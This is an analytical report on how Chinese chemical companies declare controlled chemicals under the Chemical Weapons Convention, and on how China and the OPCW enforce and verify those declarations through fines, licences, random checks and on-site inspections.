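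The test also depends on where one workshop ends and the next begins. A company that made 40 tonnes of a PSF chemical on two production lines in the same building might declare them as two workshops making 20 tonnes each, both below the 30-tonne threshold. The OPCW says that such a building is generally one plant with several units, but admits that the distinction can be hard to apply. MIIT allows the workshops in a declaration to differ from those the company uses for its own management, but their names and codes must stay the same from year to year. This makes it easier to notice if a company suddenly splits a workshop, but not if it has declared two workshops from the start.

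By 1 August 2025 the company forecasts how much of the two intermediates it will make and consume in 2026, and the months in which it will start and stop. It does not have to forecast glufosinate, because that is a DOC. By 19 January 2026 it reports how much of each of the three chemicals it made in 2025.

Some companies have to declare a Schedule 2 chemical that they make only as a byproduct. Plants that produce hexafluoropropylene, a raw material for fluorinated plastics, also produce perfluoroisobutene, a very poisonous gas. They usually destroy it on site, but MIIT still requires them to declare the gas and explain what happened to it.

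### State-owned plants, Hong Kong and Macao

These steps are the same whoever owns the plant. A subsidiary of a national state-owned group files through the city and province where its plant is located, just as a private company does. The working rules give the group's headquarters no role in the process and set out no separate route for state companies.

The form includes the owner's name, which the company takes from the certificate of land rights. If the site is a branch and the parent company holds the land, the parent's name goes there. But the appendix has no entry for whether the owner is state or private. It allows the name entered for a site to be that of a sole proprietorship, partnership or public institution, as well as an ordinary company.

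The same rules apply to state and private firms, but a city office could find it harder to question a subsidiary of a powerful state group than a small private firm. The rules address this only through the further reviews by the province and the national office.

The closest thing to an exception is the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation that runs its own cities, farms and companies in Xinjiang. The rules treat its industry department as equal to a province's, so it can report directly to the national office rather than through the Xinjiang government.

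Hong Kong and Macao file through Beijing, so the OPCW's lists of submissions have a single entry for China. Hong Kong's Trade and Industry Department asked facilities in a circular of 4 July 2025, *Anticipated Activities Involving Scheduled Chemicals in 2026* (2025), to say by 18 July whether they expected to carry out declarable activities in 2026. The reply slip, *Anticipated Activities in 2026 Involving Scheduled Chemicals* (2025), gave those that did until 25 July to send in the report forms, a week before the latest filing date on the mainland.

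### Where declarations go wrong

In a position paper on industry verification, the People's Republic of China (2023) listed the items that OPCW inspectors most often find wrong: the main activities of plants, the production capacity for Schedule 2 chemicals, the product codes for DOCs, and the number of DOC and PSF plants. This list covers all member states, so it does not show how often Chinese companies make these mistakes. But two years later MIIT told provinces to examine almost the same items most closely, which suggests that it regards them as problems in China too.

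Most of these are errors of interpretation. A company can know exactly what it makes and still choose the wrong code or count two production units as two plants. Some of the errors that the OPCW describes lead states to declare too much:

- Some companies buy the active ingredient of a pesticide, mix it with other substances and declare this as production, although no chemical reaction takes place.
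- Some count polymers as DOCs. The treaty's members excluded polymers in 1997, although a site that makes the starting material for a polymer may still have to declare that.
- Others declare sulfuric acid as a PSF chemical because it contains sulfur, but it contains no carbon and so is not a DOC at all.

Such mistakes account for a large share of unnecessary OCPF inspections. The Secretariat can seldom spot them before an inspection because the form for these sites requires so little information.

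Other mistakes make the declared figures too low. Some states have left PSF chemicals out of the total for DOCs, as if they were a separate class. Others have left out explosives and hydrocarbons made at sites that are not exempt because they also produce other DOCs. Such errors can put a site's total below the threshold, in which case no inspector will visit and find the mistake.

Trade figures are a separate and persistent problem because one state's declared exports of a chemical often do not match another's declared imports. According to China's position paper, OPCW meetings have traced this to differences in how countries collect the data, not to neglect or deliberate falsehood. The OPCW's own list of possible causes includes different methods and shipments that leave in December and arrive in January, but also inadequate national laws, and traders and customs officers who do not know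 the requirements. It is unclear from either explanation how much of the mismatch comes from China.

### The catalogue of organic chemicals

China has put the most effort into helping companies identify DOCs. A factory clerk may recognise a product by its trade name but not know whether it is a DOC, whether it contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, or which code it should have. In 2015 the national office assigned the China National Chemical Information Center to study the codes for Category Four chemicals.

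In 2018 China compiled a catalogue of around 9,000 DOCs and checked it jointly with the OPCW Secretariat. It issued this in 2019 as the *Catalogue on Certain Discrete Organic Chemicals*, which is free to download. Each entry gives the chemical's official name, any common name, registry number, molecular and structural formulas, and main use. It also states whether the chemical is a PSF chemical and gives its product code. For a product in the catalogue, the clerk can copy these answers onto the form instead of working them out.

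The catalogue cannot cover every DOC, so a company whose product is missing from it still has to apply the definition. In 2022 the OPCW added a flowchart for this purpose to its handbook.

A catalogue also does not help with errors about the plant itself, such as the number of workshops or their capacity. China has asked the Secretariat for clearer criteria on these points.

### Corrections after filing

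China may have to change a declaration after submitting it. The working rules name three situations that lead to a change: an enforcement check in China finds a wrong figure, the OPCW asks about one in a diplomatic note, or an inspection report calls for a change. A fourth clause covers all other cases. In each case, the province must get the correction from the company and send it to the national office within 10 working days. The rules themselves contain no penalty for the original mistake.

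The limit leaves plenty of time before China has to answer the OPCW. The treaty's Executive Council has urged states to give the Secretariat at least an initial response within 90 days of a request for clarification. The Secretariat sends a reminder after 60 days if the question is whether a site is open to inspection. If the state still has not replied after 90 days, the Secretariat informs the Council.

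A correction for one plant can affect other parts of the declaration. If the glufosinate maker had reported 200 tonnes of an intermediate instead of 2,000, China would have to correct both the plant's entry and the national total for that chemical. The largest corrections come when officials or inspectors discover that a Schedule 2 or 3 plant has been running for years without being declared. The OPCW then expects the state to amend the declaration for every year the plant should have been included, as far as surviving records allow.

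## How the duty to report is enforced

If a Chinese company files false figures, officials have to punish it under the State Council's 1995 regulations or MIIT's 2018 rules, and the fines in both are small. Most companies probably have little to gain from lying, because these rules attach no tax or production quota to the figures. But a true figure can reveal that a company expanded a plant without approval, or bring foreign inspectors to the site.

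American companies seem to prefer to avoid inspections too. In *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, the US Bureau of Industry and Security tells makers of DOCs to send in a form by 14 December 2026 if they will not make more than 200 tonnes in 2026, so that they avoid a possible inspection in the first three months of 2027. This rewards honest companies whose output has fallen, but the threshold could also tempt a company that made 220 tonnes to report 190.

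### The fines

China's State Council set a maximum fine of 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) for concealing data, refusing to report it, or obstructing Chinese officials who come to check. Unlawful production can bring a fine of up to 200,000 yuan, but only if the company misses a deadline to correct the problem. In serious cases the provincial government can also order the plant to stop production.

MIIT's 2018 rules apply the 50,000 yuan maximum to late, false and incomplete reports as well. They also cover changes of plan, which a company must report at least 20 working days before it exceeds its forecast. A company that refuses or obstructs an OPCW inspection gets a warning, and officials may add a fine of up to 30,000 yuan.

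Local officials usually have some discretion below these limits. Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization (2021) published a scale for its own officials, which applies until the end of 2026:

| Offence | National maximum | Shanghai's standard fine |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting late | 50,000 yuan | 10,000 yuan |
| Deliberately falsifying, omitting or concealing data | 50,000 yuan | 20,000 yuan if the company corrects it on time, 30,000 if not |
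| Refusing to report | 50,000 yuan | 40,000 yuan if the company still refuses after an order |
| Obstructing checks by Chinese officials | 50,000 yuan | 30,000 yuan |
| Refusing or obstructing an OPCW inspection | 30,000 yuan | Warning only if the company corrects it on time, 10,000 yuan if not, 30,000 if the consequences are serious |
| Producing Category Two, Three or PSF chemicals without a licence | 200,000 yuan if not corrected | 80,000 or 130,000 yuan depending on quantity, 200,000 in serious cases |

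In a data case, Shanghai's officials can reduce the fine by 5,000 yuan for each mitigating factor, such as the company confessing to a violation the officials did not know about. They add 5,000 yuan for one aggravating factor, such as causing China to fail an international inspection, and charge the full 50,000 yuan for two or more. The scale has no entry for honest mistakes in the data, so a company is unlikely to be fined if a clerk picks the wrong product code.

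The penalties differ in some odd ways. A company that lies about its output pays a smaller fine than one that openly refuses to report. A company that turns OPCW inspectors away and then relents gets only a warning, while one that obstructs Shanghai officials pays 30,000 yuan, even though a refused inspection could embarrass China in front of other treaty members.

None of these fines would trouble even a fairly small chemical company. Liuzhou Chemical, a listed company in southern China, had revenue of 106.7 million yuan and a net profit of 7.0 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to its *2025年第三季度报告* (2025). The maximum fine for false data equals about three hours of its revenue, or two days of its profit. The maximum for unlawful production equals about eight days of profit. (The company is only a yardstick for size, and may not make controlled chemicals at all.)

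The State Council could have set heavier penalties for false data. The fines for it do not grow with the size of the offence, whereas anyone who trades unlawfully in controlled chemicals loses the goods and the proceeds, and may also have to pay one to two times the value of the trade.

Small fines are common for reporting offences in China, though. Under a 2023 scale from Chongqing's Commission of Economy and Information Technology, a large energy user that files a false report on its energy use and doesn't correct it pays 10,000 to 50,000 yuan, the same maximum as for controlled chemicals. An explosives maker that exceeds its permitted output pays 100,000 to 500,000 yuan, and can lose its licence in serious cases. The government evidently treats a false declaration under the Convention more like a paperwork offence than a danger to the public.

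China has been getting stricter about chemical safety. It passed a Hazardous Chemicals Safety Law in December 2025, and World Energy's *China's Hazardous Chemicals Safety Law Officially Passed* (2026) says the law takes effect on 1 May 2026. According to the consultancy ChemLinked, the third draft proposed higher fines, personal liability for managers and bans on working in the industry. Some controlled chemicals, such as phosgene, are also hazardous, so the same plant may have to comply with both the safety law and the 1995 regulations on controlled chemicals. But officials would still use the 1995 regulations to punish a false figure in the Convention declaration.

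### American and British penalties

American fines for false reporting are not obviously higher. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 set a maximum civil penalty of $5,000 for each reporting or record-keeping violation, less than China's 50,000 yuan. Agencies have since raised the amount for inflation.

The two countries differ much more on inspections. The same act set a maximum penalty of $25,000 for refusing or obstructing an inspection, and each day counts as a separate violation. A US company that kept inspectors out for ten days could owe $250,000 at the 1998 rates, while a Chinese company would owe at most 30,000 yuan, or about $4,000. Knowing violations of either kind are also crimes in the United States, punishable by up to a year in prison.

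Britain also relies on criminal law to make companies supply information and admit inspectors. China's regulations do not make false reporting a crime in itself. They contain only a general clause on criminal liability, which leaves offences serious enough to be crimes to other laws. A Chinese manager who signs a false declaration therefore faces less personal legal risk than an American one, at least under the written law.

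### The licence as a threat

Because the fines are so small, the main reason to comply may be the risk of losing the special licence that companies need to make Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and PSF chemicals. At its rate of sales, Liuzhou Chemical would lose about 142 million yuan in revenue from a year without production, some 2,800 times the maximum fine for false data. A company with only one licensed product would have little reason to risk its licence by misreporting a few tonnes.

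It is unclear whether a company that lies in its declarations risks being refused renewal. False reporting may not count against the clean five-year record that renewal requires. MIIT could argue that such a company lacks the required ability to implement the Convention, and because that term is undefined, it would have some room to refuse.

The threat is also weaker because it may not take effect for years. Neither the 1995 regulations nor the 2018 rules provide for revoking a licence, though other laws may allow it. A company that MIIT catches lying in the first year of its licence could therefore keep producing for another four years before it has to apply for renewal, a delay the explosives rules do not allow.

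The licence may help enforcement more through the permit file, which provincial staff compare with the declaration. A company that wanted to lie would have to keep its false information consistent across several sets of papers.

British experience suggests that governments can get companies to cooperate without licensing most of them. Britain requires licences only for Schedule 1 chemicals, and issued them to 11 organisations in 2024, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero. The OPCW inspected nine industrial sites there that year, none under Schedule 1, and acknowledged first-class cooperation at all nine. But British officials can know their few hundred organisations much more easily than Chinese officials can know all of China's chemical companies.

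Ordinary DOC plants do not need a licence, so officials cannot threaten to revoke one. The maximum penalty under these rules for such a plant that hides its output is a 50,000 yuan fine. The company has to keep its production records for only one year, so an official who doubted its figures from three years earlier might have nothing to check them against.

A company that makes PSF chemicals without ever applying for a licence pays no fine for the unlicensed production if officials find it and it obeys their order to correct the violation. The fines alone therefore give it no reason to apply before it is found. But the violation could count as a record of illegal production, which would bar the company from getting a licence for five years. The bar would matter far more to such a company than the fine, and the 2018 rules leave unclear whether it applies when the company has corrected the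 violation.

### What officials check

A penalty also has little effect if nobody discovers the offence. Chongqing planned to check two companies between June and September 2025, according to the city commission's *2025年度监控化学品“双随机、一公开”执法检查工作方案* (2025). These were 18% of the companies on its list, which implies that the list had about eleven.

The commission randomly selects which companies to inspect and which officials will inspect them, under the supervision of its discipline and legal offices. This should make it harder for a company to arrange a visit from a friendly official. If a member of the public reports a specific violation, officials must investigate immediately instead of waiting for the next random selection.

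At least two officials visit the plant, and they can bring in experts from the industry. They listen to the company's account of its work, look around the site, and check its documents and ledgers. Then they present their findings, hear the company's objections, and later check that it has made any changes they ordered.

The plan covers the company's permits, its internal rules, the data and purposes it has reported, its records, and its preparations for an OPCW inspection. The commission chooses some of these items for a compulsory checklist, so officials might not compare the reported figures with the ledgers on every visit, although they could.

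If Chongqing randomly selected 18% of its companies for checks every year, a company would have about a 63% chance of being checked at least once during a five-year licence. That is quite frequent for random checks, but not much of a financial deterrent. Even if every check exposed a false declaration, and officials charged the 30,000 yuan that Shanghai charges when a false declaration isn't corrected, the expected fine would be 5,400 yuan a year.

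Chongqing's list of eleven companies is also surprisingly short for a city of more than 30 million people. China's 2015 declaration listed an average of 46 industrial facilities for each of the mainland's 31 provincial-level regions. Chongqing may have fewer of these plants than most regions, or its list may consist mainly of companies with permits and leave out many ordinary DOC plants. In the second case, the random checks would miss the same plants that the licence system misses.

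Xinjiang's Department of Industry and Information Technology deliberately left some of these plants out of a survey it ordered in April 2019 of companies that made or used controlled chemicals. It gave local offices less than four weeks to report each company's products, capacity and start date. The offices had to include every company that made or used Category One, Two, Three or PSF chemicals, but had to include makers of other DOCs only if they were above the official size threshold, which for industrial companies is 20 million yuan in annual revenue.

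A company that sells an organic chemical for 10,000 yuan a tonne could make 1,900 tonnes a year and stay below that threshold, although the Convention requires a declaration above 200 tonnes. Small companies still had to report, but because of the survey's scope, Xinjiang's officials were not looking for some of the plants that had to be declared. The department says the region has many small companies, so this omission could have been significant.

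Another regulator has found an easy way to look for such companies. In May 2026, environmental officials in Xuchang, a city in Henan province, searched the national pollution-permit database for drug-ingredient makers that used unregistered new chemicals. One company's permit mentioned such a chemical, so they visited its plant. The production ledger showed that the company had made 300 kilograms of 9-bromoanthracene over eight days in October 2024, according to the penalty decision by Xuchang's Bureau of Ecology and Environment (2026).

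This was a different offence under different rules, but 9-bromoanthracene is a DOC, and the quantity was less than a five-hundredth of the Convention's threshold. Officials who searched the same database for organic chemical plants could presumably find much larger ones that had never filed a declaration, but MIIT's working rules contain no instruction to do this.

### How often companies misreport

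The 2018 rules require officials to publish the penalties they impose, but penalty decisions about controlled chemicals are hard to find. This could mean that companies rarely break the rules, that officials rarely catch them, or that officials usually let them correct the problem without a fine. The last explanation is likely for record-keeping and inspection offences, because under Shanghai's penalty scale a company that corrects the problem on time gets only a warning. It is less likely for deliberate false reporting, which carries a fine of 20,000 yuan even if the company corrects the report.

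Checks on other kinds of data give a rough idea of how often officials find misreporting when they check companies. Shanghai's Bureau of Statistics (2025) checked 150 randomly chosen organisations in the first half of 2025 and found that 42 had supplied untrue statistics, including eight whose cases were serious enough for the bureau to take action. In the second half, the bureau (2026) found untrue figures at 8 of 51 organisations, none serious enough for a case.

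Together that is a quarter of the organisations checked. The checks covered companies of all kinds, in one of China's best-administered cities, reporting under a statistics law that has its own inspectors. Chemical companies may report more accurately because they expect foreign inspectors, or less accurately because the definitions are difficult. But it would be surprising if nearly all of their figures were correct, and the Shanghai results suggest most of the errors would be minor.

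### Illegal exports and fentanyl ingredients

The best-known accusations of evasion concern exports. The United States imposed sanctions over sales to Iran in 1997, almost seventeen months after China's rule that such exports go through designated companies took effect. China denied the American accusation. If the accusation was right, either some sellers got around the rule or a designated company made the sales.

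China then tightened its export rules. Officials may have found a real weakness, or the government may only have wanted to end a dispute with the United States. In either case, the accusation was about sales abroad, not false figures from declared plants.

The penalty for deceiving officials about exports is still light. A company that obtains an import or export approval with a fake contract or government guarantee gets a warning and may have to pay a fine of 10,000 to 30,000 yuan. It also can't apply for further approvals until it has corrected the problem. That suspension would probably hurt a trading company more than the fine.

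The trade in fentanyl ingredients provides more recent evidence about small chemical companies. In June 2023, US prosecutors charged four Chinese companies with supplying chemicals for making fentanyl, and alleged that one had disguised its shipments with false labels. China condemned the charges. Its government says it has controlled fentanyl-type drugs as a class since 2019 and that American demand causes the problem.

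Different officials deal with these chemicals under different laws. The emergency management bureau of Mengcheng county, in Anhui province, planned to work with the police in 2025 to check companies that handle certain drug precursors. The checks would cover the companies' permits, sales, transport and annual reports, including the quantities and main destinations of the chemicals. The plan gives the industry ministry's local office no part in these checks.

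The two systems share a weakness, because both depend on local officials knowing about many small companies. Fentanyl's ingredients are organic chemicals and so would generally count as DOCs, but a company can supply many drug makers with far less than the 200 tonnes that would put it in China's declaration. It also has a much stronger motive to hide than a company that makes 500 tonnes of a paint ingredient, because its customers are criminals. The fentanyl trade is therefore better evidence that small chemical companies can escape officials' attention than that declared plants lie about their output.

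## How the OPCW chooses and inspects a plant in China

The OPCW sends its own inspectors to check a company's figures, as Chinese officials also do. But it can visit only a small share of the world's declared plants. In their budget decision, its members approved 210 inspections under Article VI for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025), and these have to cover every class of plant in every country. The treaty also limits inspections of most of China's plants to 20 a year.

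### Choosing by risk or at random

The OPCW carries out an initial inspection of every Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold, and its Secretariat then decides how often to return. It must consider the risk that the chemical, the site and its activities pose to the treaty's aims, according to the treaty's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities related to such Chemicals*, as reproduced on the South African legal site Acts Online. Inspectors visit British Schedule 2 sites every three to four years on average, according to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a UK government guide for companies expecting inspections.

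The Secretariat picks Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs at random, but some are more likely to be picked than others. The treaty requires the selection to take into account a fair geographical spread and what the Secretariat knows about each site. For OCPFs, the treaty also mentions proposals by member states, but the members have not agreed how these would work, so the OPCW's method for OCPFs leaves them out. That method is officially temporary, although by 2022 it was in its eleventh year.

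The method depends on a score for how relevant each OCPF is to the Convention. The Secretariat developed the first version, called A14, in 2000. In the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011), the Director-General replaced it with A15 for inspections from January 2012. A15 combines five values:

| Feature of the site | Value |
|---|---|
| Number of plants that make DOCs | The number itself |
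| Total output of DOCs | 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year, 1 for less or more |
| PSF plants | 7 if there is at least one, otherwise 1 |
| Product group | 1, 3 or 7, depending on the product code |
| Last inspection | 1 if there was none in the past ten years, otherwise 0.1 for each year since |

The only difference from A14 is the values for product groups, which the Secretariat changed to fit what inspectors had found at plants. Pesticides and weedkillers, code 591, now get a 7, while "other organic chemicals", code 516, get a 3. A clerk who enters 516 for a weedkiller therefore makes the site look less relevant than it is.

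The largest sites get the same value for output as the smallest. The OPCW gives no reason, but a very large plant is probably more likely to be built around a single product, which would make it harder to convert to making a nerve agent than a medium-sized plant that switches between products.

All of these values come from declarations or from the OPCW's own inspection records. The Secretariat can therefore target its inspections without asking states for more information, but a careless or dishonest declaration will distort the score.

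### The three pools

Each year the Secretariat ranks each country's never-inspected OCPFs by score. The top third go into pool A, the middle third into pool B and the bottom third into pool C. It then merges each pool across countries, so there is one pool A for the whole world. Sites it has already inspected go into a separate pool D.

The Secretariat first sets aside some inspections for return visits to sites in pool D. It takes 85% of the rest from pool A, 10% from B and 5% from C. The plan for 2021, for example, had 162 inspections, of which 27 were return visits, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2022). That left 135, so about 115 would have come from pool A, 13 or 14 from pool B and 7 from pool C. (The pandemic meant that inspectors carried out only 38 OCPF inspections that year.)

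The small shares for pools B and C mean that no site above the threshold can rule out an inspection. The OPCW calls this a balance between targeting and deterrence.

The OPCW then calculates each country's chance of being selected in each pool. Half of that chance depends on how many sites the country has in the pool. Each country gets one point plus half the square root of that number, and its share of all countries' points determines this half of its chance. The other half is calculated the same way, but with the total of the sites' scores instead of their number.

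Because of the square root, a country's points rise much more slowly than its number of sites. A country with four sites in pool A gets two points for them, and a country with 350 gets about 10.4. The second country has almost 90 times as many sites but only about five times as many points. On this half of the calculation, each of its sites is therefore about 17 times less likely to be picked than a site in the first country.

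The larger country in this example is probably much like China. In the selection for 2022, four countries each had between 50 and 350 sites in pool A, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023). The OPCW does not name them, but China is very likely at or near the top of that range.

Finally, the Secretariat divides each country's chance among its sites. It splits the half based on numbers equally among them, and the half based on scores in proportion to each site's score. Suppose a country has two sites in a pool, with scores of 90 and 10, and the two halves of its chance are equal. If the country is drawn, the first site has a 70% chance of being chosen and the second has 30%, so a score nine times as high makes an inspection only a little more than twice as likely.

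The scores have some effect on selection overall. Sites that scored 100 or more made up 22% of all inspectable OCPFs but 40% of those selected for 2022. The OPCW had expected 54% when it introduced the method.

Within pool A, the scores barely helped direct inspections to the more important plants. Sites that scored below 10 made up 14% of the pool but 25% of the sites selected from it. This is probably because a country with only a few unimportant plants still has its top third placed in pool A, and the square root then gives those plants a good chance of being selected.

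The OPCW is also running out of new sites to visit in most countries. Of the 79 countries with inspectable sites, three-quarters had few or no uninspected OCPFs left, and the OPCW expected that within a few years only four or five would still have many. China is almost certainly one of these, but the treaty doesn't allow inspectors to spend more and more of their time there.

### The limit of 20 inspections a year

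In one calendar year, a country may receive no more Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections combined than three plus 5% of the plant sites it has declared in the two classes, or 20, "whichever of these two figures is lower". This limit is in the OCPF part of the treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*. The Schedule 3 rules contain the same limit in almost the same words, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy, *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*.

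A country with 40 declared sites can receive 3 + 2 = 5 of these inspections a year. For a country with 1,500 sites, the same calculation gives 3 + 75 = 78, so the limit of 20 applies instead. At these rates, if inspectors never returned to a site, they would need eight years to see every site in the first country and 75 years in the second.

The limit of 20 inspections applies once a country has 340 sites, and China has far more. Without the limit, the 1,211 Category Four facilities it declared in 2015 would alone have allowed 63 inspections.

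The figures that China published for 2015 and 2016 fit the limit exactly:

| Inspections in China | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Schedule 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Category Four (OCPFs) | 9 | 13 |
| *Schedule 3 and Category Four together* | *20* | *20* |
| Chemical weapons abandoned by Japan | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 36 | 39 |

The 2015 figures come from China's annual report, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*, and the 2016 figures from *On-site Inspections by OPCW*, a chapter of the next year's report. The split between Schedule 3 and Category Four changed a lot, but the total was 20 in both years. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. It means the treaty, not the OPCW's budget or any reluctance in Beijing, determined how many of these inspections China received.

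Schedule 2 inspections do not count towards the limit, so inspectors made 27 visits to Chinese industry in 2015 and 28 in 2016. The 2016 visits covered ten provinces and province-level cities. Almost two-thirds were in three coastal provinces (nine in Jiangsu, five in Zhejiang and four in Shandong), presumably because much of the chemical industry is there.

When the draw picks too many sites in one country, the Secretariat gives the extra inspections to other countries, following the order of the draw. Asian countries had 59% of the inspectable OCPFs in the selection for 2022 but 51% of the planned inspections. The square root and the limit probably both contributed to the gap.

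The limit also affects a government's incentive to declare honestly. A country with 200 sites can face one more inspection for every 20 sites it adds, so it has a slight reason to leave some out. China has no such reason, because it could declare another 500 OCPFs without having to accept any more Schedule 3 or OCPF inspections. A company that owns an undeclared plant still has a reason not to report it, because a declared plant could be drawn for inspection.

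Mistaken declarations are also expensive under a fixed limit, because an unnecessary inspection presumably uses up one of the 20 visits.

### Notice and arrival

The time limits depend on the class of the site. The treaty sets the notice periods and the maximum time on site. The last column shows what inspectors check, according to the British guide.

| Class | Minimum notice to the government | Maximum time on site | Declarations that inspectors check |
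|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours before the team enters the country | No limit | Previous three years |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before the team reaches the site | 96 hours | Previous three years |
| Schedule 3 and OCPFs | 120 hours before the team reaches the site | 24 hours | Previous year |

Inspectors and the government can agree to extend an inspection. In all classes, the team has up to 24 hours after the inspection to write its preliminary report and go through it with the plant and the government.

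Suppose the draw picks a site in Jiangsu that makes a drug ingredient containing sulfur. At least five days before the team is due there, the OPCW tells the Chinese government the site's name, the inspectors' names, and when and where they will arrive. *General Rules of Verification*, the part of the treaty that covers all inspections, requires China to acknowledge the message within an hour (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site).

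China can object to individual inspectors on the OPCW's general list without giving a reason. But an objection takes 30 days to come into effect, and China can't remove anyone from a team after it has received notice of the inspection. This prevents a government from delaying a visit by rejecting the inspectors assigned to it.

The team usually has two to four members, or up to six if it plans to take samples. It lands at a point of entry that China has chosen in advance. Chinese officials may check that the team's equipment is on the OPCW's approved list, and they must get the team to the plant within 12 hours of its arrival. The inspectors have much the same immunity as diplomats, and nobody may search their papers.

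The national implementation office in MIIT organises the visit. Under MIIT's 2018 rules, the local industry department must coordinate with other local departments to provide transport, security and health services. The plant must provide a workspace and a means of communication for the inspectors and the Chinese officials who escort them. The OPCW reimburses the government for the team's lodging, meals, interpreters and similar costs.

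One team can also visit several sites on the same trip, which saves the OPCW money. China reported five consecutive inspections in both 2015 and 2016.

### At the plant

The British guide describes in detail what happens next. Chinese practice may differ on minor points, but inspections in both countries follow the same treaty rules.

The plant's managers first brief the inspectors on the site, its products and its safety rules. The treaty allows three hours for this, but an hour is usually enough. The briefing is important at an OCPF because the inspectors arrive knowing very little about the site. The declaration does not name the site's DOCs, so the inspectors may not learn what they are until they arrive.

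The inspectors may then tour the site, and they draw up a plan of what they want to see. At an OCPF they concentrate on the plants that make DOCs, especially PSF plants. They may also ask to see control rooms, disused plants, warehouses, laboratories and waste treatment. British companies should also expect inspectors to be interested in their first aid rooms and fire stations, probably because a plant that secretly made a nerve agent would need antidotes and protective equipment that an ordinary drug factory would not.

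Chinese officials can accompany the inspectors everywhere but must not delay them. Inspectors may interview any employee, but only with a government representative in the room. The representative can object to a question as irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the team submits the question in writing. The team can record any refusal in its report.

The inspectors do not touch the plant's equipment. If they want to see a pump running or a tank measured, they ask the staff to run or measure it. They also can't take their own photographs. They must ask the plant or the government to take them, and can ask for another if the first does not show what they wanted.

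After the tour, the inspectors compare the declaration with the company's records. At an OCPF they check the total quantity of DOCs made in the previous year, along with the owner, the address, the product codes and the number of plants. For scheduled chemicals they also do a mass balance to test whether all of the chemical is accounted for.

For example, a plant might start the year with 100 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride and make another 5,000. If it sold 4,600 tonnes, used 350 in its own pesticides and had 150 left at the end of December, all 5,100 tonnes would be accounted for. If the sales invoices came to only 4,100 tonnes, the inspectors would ask where the other 500 went.

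At Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, the treaty lets inspectors see records only if they and the government agree that this would help the inspection, which is a weaker right than they have at other sites. But China's 2018 rules require companies to supply the data. Companies must keep records for three years for Schedule 2 chemicals and for at least one year for Schedule 3 chemicals and DOCs, which roughly matches the years that inspectors check.

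Inspectors rarely take samples. In both 2015 and 2016, they sampled at one Schedule 2 site in China, and China reported no sampling at other classes of site. The treaty also allows sampling at those sites, to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals.

The plant's staff normally take the samples while the inspectors watch, and the government can keep a duplicate. The inspectors analyse the samples on site if possible. If the results remain unclear, the OPCW can send samples to at least two outside laboratories, but it needs the government's consent to do this for Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs.

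### How companies protect their secrets

A chemical company has good reason to worry that these visits will expose its trade secrets. Its process may be worth far more than any fine, and the inspectors come from other countries, some of which have competing companies. China's 2018 rules require officials who handle declarations to keep companies' commercial and technical secrets, but the rules cannot bind the OPCW's inspectors, so the treaty has its own protections.

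The main one is called managed access. It lets a government limit what inspectors see, provided that it finds another way to answer their questions. The detailed rules are in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, because the treaty's drafters wrote them for challenge inspections, but they also apply to OCPFs. Among other things, a government may:

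- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover equipment, and log off computers and turn off displays
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether scheduled chemicals, or the substances they break down into, are present
- let inspectors choose some of the buildings to enter instead of seeing all of them
- in exceptional cases, allow only individual inspectors into certain areas.

The restriction on sampling protects a company's recipe. A full analysis of what is in a reactor could reveal to a competitor which solvent or catalyst the company uses. Inspectors need to know only whether the sample contains, for example, sarin or something that sarin turns into, and the restricted analysis shows them nothing more.

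The treaty's limits on where inspectors can go depend on what they came to check, and no place is on a list of sites they may never enter. At Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, they must concentrate on the declared plants. They can visit other parts of the site only to resolve an ambiguity, and only as far as the government agrees. At a Schedule 3 plant, the areas open to them include the pipes, controls and waste equipment, but only the outside of the reaction vessels. They may not ask for information the inspection does not require, such as prices or research plans unrelated to the declaration.

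If the government keeps an object covered, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the object has no forbidden purpose. It might lift part of the cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. This works well if the secret is a machine's shape and inspectors only need to know that the machine isn't making nerve agents, but less well if they need to see the secret itself. The UK government advises companies to use these measures sparingly, because routine use would make inspectors suspicious and lead to more questions.

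The inspectors' final report may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and the OPCW must keep it confidential. In Britain, officials check that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives before leaving and that they take no documents without the company's full consent.

### What inspectors can find, and what happens next

Before leaving, the inspectors give the government and the plant their preliminary findings in writing. The head of the team signs them, and a government representative countersigns to show that the government has seen them. The team has 10 days after the inspection to complete the final report, which it immediately sends to the government. The report and any government comments must reach the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection.

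Most discrepancies are minor, such as a wrong product code or plant count. The inspectors mark these as points on which to "gather further information", and the OPCW usually just recommends that the company correct the entry in its next declaration.

An "issue requiring further attention" is more serious. It means the company left out something it should have declared or gave a figure that was far off. A glufosinate maker that declared its weedkiller but not the two Schedule 2 intermediates would be a clear case. These issues occur mostly at Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites, and relatively few arise worldwide each year.

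Such an issue stays open until the government corrects and resubmits the declaration. In China, the province has the usual 10 working days to get the new figures from the company. The finding doesn't mean anyone made a weapon. Inspectors may be satisfied that a plant made only weedkiller even though its paperwork was badly wrong.

An "uncertainty" means the inspectors could not confirm something they came to check. This can happen if the company lacks the records for a mass balance, or if the team did not see enough of the site to rule out Schedule 1 chemicals. In the phosphorus trichloride example, the missing 500 tonnes would probably become an uncertainty if the company had lost the relevant invoices and could not otherwise explain the gap.

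Uncertainties are very rare, and governments take them seriously because they suggest to other members that the country may be breaking the treaty. If the government cannot clear one up, the Director-General must inform the Executive Council.

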